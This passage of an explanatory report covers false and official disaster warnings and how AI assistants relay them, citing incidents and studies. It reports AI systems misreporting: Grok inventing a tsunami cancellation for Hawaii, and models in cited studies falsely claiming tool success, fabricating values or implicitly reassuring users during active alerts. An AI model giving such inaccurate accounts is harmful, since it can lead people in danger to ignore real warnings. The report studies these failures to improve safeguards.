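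*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to enable the people who oversee an AI system to remain aware of automation bias. This duty covers only systems that the act classes as high-risk, which may not include every hazard detector. Awareness alone may also not stop a tired scientist at 3 a.m. from trusting the software too much. An agency could ask its staff to examine the recordings and write down their own judgment before they see the software's probability. It could also slip a few known false events into the queue and count how many its reviewers accept.

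### One official voice, or open data?

Official services argue that only they should issue public warnings. The China Earthquake Administration gave its reasons on September 2, 2026, nine days after the false Chengdu alert. It said that different networks, software and alert policies produce different warnings, so people who receive several can't tell which one to believe and may stop responding. It also warned of panic and public disorder.

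China has written much of this into law. Article 52 of its earthquake law requires the unified release of earthquake information, and 27 provinces explicitly forbid anyone to issue early warnings without authorization, according to the administration. Article 52 refers to earthquake information in general, and the administration is seeking an amendment to add provisions on early warning. Article 22 of the Meteorology Law makes official stations responsible for public forecasts and severe weather warnings and requires them to update or correct these promptly, according to the city of Xinyang's notes on a local standard.

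The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather, climate and water, takes a similar position on AI. In October 2025 its congress endorsed adding AI to the global forecasting infrastructure and adopted a call that stresses the "single official and authoritative voice" of national weather services (WMO, 2025). According to the WMO's *Artificial intelligence*, human experts remain responsible for evaluating AI output and interpreting its uncertainty. Celeste Saulo, the organization's secretary-general, said in *AI in Disaster Resilience* (WMO, 2026) that people trust official warnings because public institutions know the local risks and remain accountable. Those institutions are the WMO's members, so it has a stake in who decides.

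The ITU recommends "human oversight for life-safety decisions" and clear accountability. This makes more sense if it means that named people set the thresholds, monitor the system and answer for its errors, because requiring a person to approve every warning would rule out earthquake early warning.

Official services make mistakes too. In October 2021, a system malfunction caused Sichuan's earthquake bureau to announce a magnitude 8.1 earthquake that had not happened, according to Jo's *China Sichuan Province Earthquake Bureau 8.1 Earthquake... False Report*. If only one organization has the data, outsiders cannot tell whether that organization is wrong or hiding something.

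The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since one is about warnings and the other is mostly about data. The WMO calls for open data and open-source tools as well as a single voice. The ITU's *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025), which is non-binding guidance, also favors a recognized authority for warnings, but it recommends transparent forecasting systems so that others can find biases and gaps in the data. An agency can therefore publish its recordings, detector output and probabilities, and leave instructions such as "evacuate" to one authority.

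Whoever publishes a map of probabilities would have to label it carefully, because people could mistake it for an alert. People have made that mistake even with a general educational message. On May 11, 2026, the earthquake agency of Guangdong province texted residents that early warnings can save lives. Some took the message for a warning, and one ran downstairs, according to The Standard's *Educational earthquake SMS mistaken for imminent warning by Guangdong netizens* (2026).

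### Private alert operators

ShakeAlert's private partners deliver alerts that the USGS system generates. Google's phone-based system also detects earthquakes itself, which adds another source of warnings in countries that already have a public system. Bostrom, McBride and colleagues (2022), in *Great expectations for earthquake early warnings on the United States West Coast*, warn that several providers in one place may confuse people, and that private systems may not have the same legal and social obligations as public ones.

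China encourages private companies to deliver official alerts but not to detect earthquakes themselves. Some 30 companies and broadcasters, including Huawei, Xiaomi and Tencent, have agreements to pass on official alerts for free. The Chengdu institute had similar agreements for Sichuan from 2023 and Xinjiang from 2025, and these limited it to official alerts. The administration says that the institute repeatedly sent out its own results in other provinces, and that Sichuan's earthquake agency ended its agreement with the institute on July 22, 2026.

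A month later, the institute's false alert of a magnitude 7.7 earthquake still reached phones across the country. According to the administration, it went out under the name of the official China Earthquake Early Warning Network, so recipients could not have recognized it as unofficial. Vivo, one of the phone brands that delivered the alert, was also connected to the official network. Phone makers could enforce the rule at the point of delivery, where it failed, by accepting only alerts with a digital signature from an authorized sender.

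China has had rules specifically for AI weather services since June 1, 2025. The China Meteorological Administration's *Measures for AI Meteorological Application Services of China promulgated* (2025) calls them the first legal standard of their kind among WMO members. Providers must register with the weather authorities, acquire data legally, maintain technical safeguards and set up complaint channels, according to MLex's *China issues rules for AI-based meteorological-app services* (2025). Akin Gump's *China's Measures for Artificial Intelligence Meteorological Application Services* (2025) adds that the rules also cover security assessments and the labeling of AI-generated content. The rules would help an authority find out who issued a bad AI forecast, but registering providers doesn't make their forecasts accurate.

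### What to tell the duty scientist

A duty scientist who gets only "anomaly, 87%" can do little except trust the software or ignore it. The false alert in Nevada in December 2025 shows what else the report should contain. The USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the alert to five stations. Three sent false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centers, one had a malfunctioning seismometer, and one, in a city, picked up local noise.

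On June 8, 2026, Japan's software falsely detected a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in Miyagi prefecture and forecast shaking from it. The JMA explained that day that the software had picked up waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake that struck near the Philippines about seven minutes earlier. The agency promised to look into better ways of recognizing distant earthquakes. Four months later, it issued the magnitude 9.9 warning, which also began with a distant earthquake.

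The form below is a synthesis, and no agency has adopted or tested it as a whole. Its entries for the Norvale swarm are invented and assume that nobody has yet checked the detector's output.

| Item | Entry for Norvale | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 400 small earthquakes in ten days; recordings attached, with a list of working stations that recorded nothing | Analysts in nuclear-test monitoring use silent stations to spot false events |
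| Data quality | 10 of 12 stations working; no communication faults found | USGS account of the Nevada alert |
| Rival explanations | Quarry blasts, a distant earthquake, a faulty sensor, last week's software update | USGS and JMA accounts; the effect of new detectors on earthquake catalogs |
| Probability and base rate | 0.5% this week for magnitude 6 or more; usually 0.005% | Bayes' rule; the commission set up after L'Aquila |
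| Past record | 20 swarms reported in five years; analysts confirmed 17, and no large earthquake followed | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on giving users accurate expectations of a system |
| Not checked | Nobody has looked at the recordings; the detector's training data contained no swarm this dense | ITU warning about signals outside the range of the training data |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today, or when a new report replaces it | The expiry field in the Common Alerting Protocol |

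The detector's past record, with 17 of 20 swarms confirmed, shows that it is good at finding swarms but is almost no help in judging whether this one will lead to a large earthquake. If each swarm has a 0.5% chance of leading to one, 17 swarms would pass without a large earthquake about 92% of the time.

If nobody has opened the report by its expiry time, it should also pass to a second person. If it just disappeared from the screen, that would look like an all-clear even though nobody had read the finding.

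### Corrections and cancellations

In the survey by Bostrom and colleagues, more than 40% said they would want to know immediately what had happened after a false alert, and slightly more said the same about a missed alert. The first correction therefore has to go out before anyone knows the cause. Graff reported that after the Nevada alert, the USGS removed the earthquake from its website within moments. The Chengdu institute apologized and published its successive estimates within three hours.

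A correction should use every channel that carried the alert and reach the same people. In Guangdong, the original alert was a text message, but the clarification was an article that appeared more than an hour later, so someone who had run into the street might never have seen it.

It should also be clear who has the authority to withdraw an alert. In August 2015, the Chengdu institute sent a false alert about an earthquake at Beichuan. The national seismic network called the information inaccurate, and 47 minutes later the provincial government confirmed a false alarm. The institute's founder said the alert was a planned drill, according to China Daily's *False quake warning sent to cellphones* (2015). Shenzhen avoids such disputes for most weather hazards because a 2021 regulation makes the city's weather bureau responsible for issuing, updating and lifting warnings.

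An agency can give the full explanation later. On the day of the Nevada alert, the USGS could say only that something in the field had probably set it off, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'*. An early account from Nevada attributed the alert to a power fault at one station. The USGS published the list of five faulty readings 40 days after the alert, and still called its analysis preliminary. An agency that presents its first guess as the cause may have to correct that explanation as well as the alert.

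Brenda Mackie of University College London writes in *False Alarms and Near Misses* that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. She also advises agencies to include false alarm ratios when they measure a warning system's performance.

A cancellation withdraws only one statement, so people may still be in danger. After Japan's false forecast in June 2026, the JMA correctly reported that no earthquake had shaken the country at that time. But a real magnitude 8.2 earthquake had struck near the Philippines, and an earthquake of that size can cause a tsunami, so the JMA's report would not have been an all-clear for people on the coast.

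A short cancellation could read: "The 8:45 alert was wrong. No earthquake has struck this area. We are looking for the cause. An earthquake is as likely today as on any other day." During an earthquake swarm the last sentence would be false, so the agency should give the current probability instead. If engineers have switched off part of the system while they look for the fault, the agency must add that the next alert may come late or not at all.

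## Can AI assistants pass on warnings safely?

Software outside the warning system can also produce a false all-clear. On July 29, 2025, as a tsunami crossed the Pacific from Kamchatka, some people asked chatbots for safety advice. Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X, gave users a false report that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had canceled Hawaii's warning at 3:23 p.m., along with the statement "Hawaii is safe," according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*.

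### The cancellation that never happened

The table combines the official messages of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) with a timeline from *PTWC Response as a US TWC*, by the center's director, McCreery.

| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:33 p.m. | Tsunami watch |
| 2:03 p.m. | A deep-ocean sensor measures a wave 0.9 meters above normal sea level |
| 2:43 p.m. | Tsunami warning (message 3) |
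| 3:23 p.m. | No message |
| 3:51 p.m. | The warning "continues in effect" (message 4) |
| 7:10 p.m. | The first waves reach Hawaii |
| 10:38 p.m. | The center downgrades the warning to an advisory |
| 8:58 a.m. the next day | The center cancels the advisory |

The center numbers its messages, so we can be sure it sent none between 2:43 and 3:51. Grok attributed the cancellation to data showing no significant waves, but the sensor reading had already confirmed a major tsunami. The first wave was not due in Hawaii until 7:17 p.m., so calm water there in the afternoon was not evidence that the threat had passed.

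Four minutes after this answer, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were in force for Hawaii and parts of Alaska. Two people asking about the same warning could therefore get opposite answers. Most people look for confirmation before acting on a warning, so a wrong answer can lead them to disregard the official message. X did not respond to the reporters, and it is unclear whether Grok misread a source or made up the time.

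Users reported similar errors in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that often appear above search results. This evidence is weaker because it consists of users' own reports, and one user had added "+ai" to the search to make a summary appear. Google replied that its search results update quickly and that it was by then showing a dedicated alert.

Even the real downgrade was easy to misreport. In *10:50 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning Downgraded* (2025), the Kauai Emergency Management Agency told evacuees not to return until the county had checked the coast. One minute later, the Honolulu Department of Emergency Management told evacuees on Oahu in its *10:45 PM UPDATE* (2025) that they could go home. Kauai gave its all-clear in *11:15 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning downgraded* (2025) and added a correction at 11:25 saying that evacuations were no longer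 required. For roughly half an hour, a report that "people in Hawaii may return home" would have been wrong for Kauai.

### Replaying real weather alerts

These examples can't show how often an assistant gets a warning wrong. Fadurudeen (2026) measured this with real US alerts in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*. The study grew out of an incident during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona. A version of Fadurudeen's assistant without access to alerts said none were active, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

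The assistant, Stormwise, takes a location, fetches the current weather and any official alerts, and passes them to a language model, in this case Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model must return a main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme," a list of preparations and its reasoning. From October 19 to 23, 2026, Fadurudeen's software checked for alerts every ten minutes and saved them with the current weather, which let him test several versions of the assistant on the same situation.

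The 117 saved cases consist of 69 with an active alert, 32 quiet cases in the United States, and 16 from places abroad that the National Weather Service doesn't cover. Fadurudeen counted a response as false reassurance if it claimed or implied that there was no alert or no hazard while an alert was active.

| Version | Sees alerts | Instructions | False reassurance | Any alarm in quiet cases | Moderate alarm or higher in quiet cases |
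|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Full | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts only | Yes | Neutral | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) | 1 of 32 (3.1%) |
| Blind | No | Neutral | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 31 of 32 (96.9%) | 15 of 32 (46.9%) |
| Blind with disclosure | No | Neutral, plus an instruction to say that it can't see alerts and point to official sources | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 32 of 32 (100%) | 15 of 32 (46.9%) |
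| Plain question | No | None | 0 of 69 | Not measured | Not measured |

When the user asked only how to prepare in a given place, the model always asked what they were preparing for, so the zero in the last row is not a success.

Access to alerts eliminated false reassurance in this test. Instructing assistants to disclose the gap did not reduce it; the rate rose from 37.7% to 44.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. In all 57 failures the assistant reassured the user implicitly, for example by describing calm conditions, and no response repeated the flat denial from Tucson.

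The disclosure result is weaker evidence about the effect of disclosure than it seems, because the model mostly ignored the instruction. It said that it could not see alerts in only 12 of the 69 responses. Fadurudeen put all 12 in a separate category, even if they also sounded reassuring, so the true rate of false reassurance may be higher than 44.9%.

Without access to official alerts, the model gave both false reassurance and false alarms. If 10,000 people asked it for advice, 200 of them while an official alert was active, then at the study's rates it would falsely reassure about 75 of the 200 and give at least a moderate alarm to about 4,600 of the other 9,800.

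### One sentence for quiet days

The alerts-only version had the same data as the production version but raised an alarm in most quiet cases, nearly always with a severity of "minor." The production instructions include a sentence for quiet days that tells the model to say briefly that there are no alerts and not to invent urgency.

Fadurudeen tested this sentence separately, after registering the hypothesis. Adding it to the neutral instructions cut the number of quiet cases with any alarm from 28 to 10 out of 32. Removing it from the production instructions raised the number only from zero to one. The sentence alone can therefore prevent many of these alarms, but something else in the production instructions can also prevent them, and Fadurudeen has not identified what.

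The study also found two ordinary software faults. All ten tsunami warnings in an early version of the dataset were nationwide tests. Fadurudeen noticed only because one of the model's responses identified a message as a test. Stormwise did not check the status field that marks tests, so it could have shown a user a test as a real tsunami warning.

The other fault was a limit on the length of responses. The production version gave no guidance in three of the 69 alert cases, probably because the responses needed almost all of the permitted length. When Fadurudeen reran those cases, the responses just fit within the same limit. An assistant with such a limit is most likely to fail in complicated situations, when people need the most information.

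### How reliable are the figures?

Fadurudeen first measured false reassurance with a program that searched the responses for certain word patterns. The program missed 53 of the 57 failures that he later found by reading every response. It gave rates of 21.7% for the blind version and 5.8% for the one with the disclosure instruction, so a developer who trusted it would have concluded that the instruction solved most of the problem. An early trial with 16 cases was even more misleading, because it showed no false reassurance under that instruction.

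The hand labels have weaknesses too. Fadurudeen, who had built the assistant, was the only rater. In a first pass, he found false reassurance in six of the production version's 66 responses (9.1%). He then wrote finer categories and no longer counted any of the six as false reassurance, because each had mentioned the hazard and either played it down or dealt with it correctly.

The main comparison holds under a much stricter definition of failure. If we also count every response that downplayed the alert or addressed the wrong hazard, the failure rate is 11% for the production version (7 of 66) and 4% for the alerts-only version (3 of 69), compared with 75% for the blind version (52 of 69).

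Finding no failures in 66 responses is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.5%, and finding no alarms in 32 quiet cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 11%. The 69 alert cases came from only 59 separate events and included no tornado or hurricane alerts and none at the highest severity. The computer that recorded them was asleep for 77% of the period, so it probably missed many short warnings. Fadurudeen tested one model, which is no longer Anthropic's latest, and did not assess whether its advice was good.

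### When an instruction to be honest helps

In another study, telling models to disclose failures reduced false claims of success. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six language models 100 tasks in which a software tool had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing. Without special instructions, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that had not happened. This fell to 9.3% when models were told to disclose the limitation and make no unsupported claims, and to 0.8% when they had to use a format with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. The disclosure instruction helped some models far more than others. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 34% to 3%, while NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3 fell only from 26.5% to 20.5%.

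The input to Zhu and colleagues' models showed that something had failed. Fadurudeen's blind model was shown no error, and although its instructions mentioned the missing alerts, its weather data looked normal.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values with tools that never returned a usable one. The model never made up a value or a false excuse when the tool reported an error, but it did so in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success and returned a blacked-out value. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" on a status line before answering cut the overall rate of fabrication from 14.1% to 0.87%.

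The most effective remedies in both studies required the model to fill in a field about what it had received. The output format Fadurudeen describes has no field for whether the model received any alerts. This may be why the model so often did not follow the disclosure instruction, but he did not test adding such a field.

A general request to be careful seems to help less. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, introduced faults into tasks that required several tools. Models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Asking two of the models to check each result made no difference.

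A failed query can also return an empty result, which an assistant can mistake for good news. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, found commercial data services that return an empty list when they can't interpret a query. A search for people with the job level "vp" gave 28,417 results, while the same search with "vice_president" gave none. Twelve language models using such services detected the failure in 12% of cases and wrongly told the user that no matching records existed in 41%. Listing the accepted terms where software could check them solved the problem. An alert service that expects a zone code could likewise return an empty list if the assistant sends the name of a town, and the assistant would then report that the town has no warnings.

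Even a clear refusal from a search tool doesn't stop every model from answering. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested a search tool changed to report that it had found no reliable results when its index lacked the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models then usually declined to answer, but the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 nearly always answered from memory and were right 39% of the time. A model's memory can help with general knowledge, but it contains nothing about a warning issued this afternoon. A low-confidence notice above the usual search results also had little effect on the models tested with it, so labeling an old web page as possibly outdated may not stop a model from using it.

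### Safeguards around generated advice

People often struggle to communicate about disasters, and chatbots could help if the public takes them seriously, Bittle (2026) suggests in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* Some developers therefore surround the model with checks instead of relying on its instructions alone. Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, describes Climate RADAR, a system that turns data on floods and heat waves into personal advice. Its safeguards work at several stages:

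- A filter blocks advice that breaks safety rules or local regulations.
- Each recommendation carries its data sources and a measure of uncertainty.
- Software checks the text against the system's own risk estimate, and refers doubtful cases to a person.
- The first notification goes to at most 20% of the people at risk for two minutes, and the system corrects or withdraws a message within three minutes if the estimated risk falls far enough.
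- An operator must approve citywide sirens and the opening of shelters.

In an evaluation with 52 participants and a city pilot, the share of people who took the recommended action rose from 41.9% to 79.4%, and the typical response time fell from 20.3 to 11.7 minutes. But the conventional alerts in Lim's earlier simulation were only messages like "Flood risk in your area," so people may simply have responded to clearer advice. Lim gives no separate results for the safeguards. The measure also doesn't show whether the people who acted needed to.

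The safeguards also depend on the hazard. Delaying most notifications by two minutes may be acceptable before a heat wave, but not before earthquake shaking. An operator can approve one message to a whole city, but nobody can review thousands of individual chatbot answers in the minutes after a tsunami warning.

### Rules for an assistant

An assistant should treat "no alert found" and "alerts not checked" as different results. The software that fetches the alerts can detect which applies, so it should pass the model an explicit status instead of an empty list. The developer can also set the wording for each result in advance. The answers below are invented examples.

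| Result of the check | Answer |
|---|---|
| Alert found | "The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for Tucson at 2:10 p.m. It lasts until 5 p.m. Stay away from washes and low roads." |
| No alert found | "At 3:40 p.m. the National Weather Service listed no alerts for Tucson. If you see water rising, don't wait for one." |
| Check failed | "I could not check official alerts, so I don't know whether a warning is in force. Please check with the National Weather Service or local radio." |
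| Last check too old | "At 1 p.m. a tsunami warning was in force for your area. I can't confirm that it has ended, so keep following it." |
| Place not covered | "I can't see official alerts for Chennai. Please check with the local weather service." |

An AI assistant that passes on an alert should tell the user who issued it, where it applies and when it was issued. On the night of the tsunami, these details would have shown evacuees on Kauai that Honolulu's permission to return did not apply to them. They would also let a user see when an answer relies on a message several hours old.

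As with Chile's all-clear in 2010, a cancellation needs stronger evidence than a warning. An assistant should report a cancellation only if it has the official cancellation message for that place. It should not infer one from a late update, since the tsunami center promised messages at least hourly, but the next four after the warning came 68 to 89 minutes apart. In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) argues that authorities should announce an all-clear as deliberately as a warning and always sign it digitally. Software could then check the signature before the model mentions the cancellation.

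Filtering by status is the easiest rule to follow. Ordinary code can discard tests, drafts and exercises before they reach the model, so the model doesn't have to identify them.

Finally, developers should test for false reassurance and false alarms together, since an assistant can avoid either one by always giving the same answer. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) takes a similar approach to tools in general, pairing tasks that require a tool with control tasks that don't. For warnings, tests should include active alerts, quiet days, failed checks, test messages and recent cancellations. A person should read at least a sample of the answers, and the developer should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

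Such a test would need about 380 separate warnings, all handled without false reassurance, to show that an assistant's true rate of false reassurance is probably below 1%. This estimate uses Fadurudeen's method for calculating margins of error.
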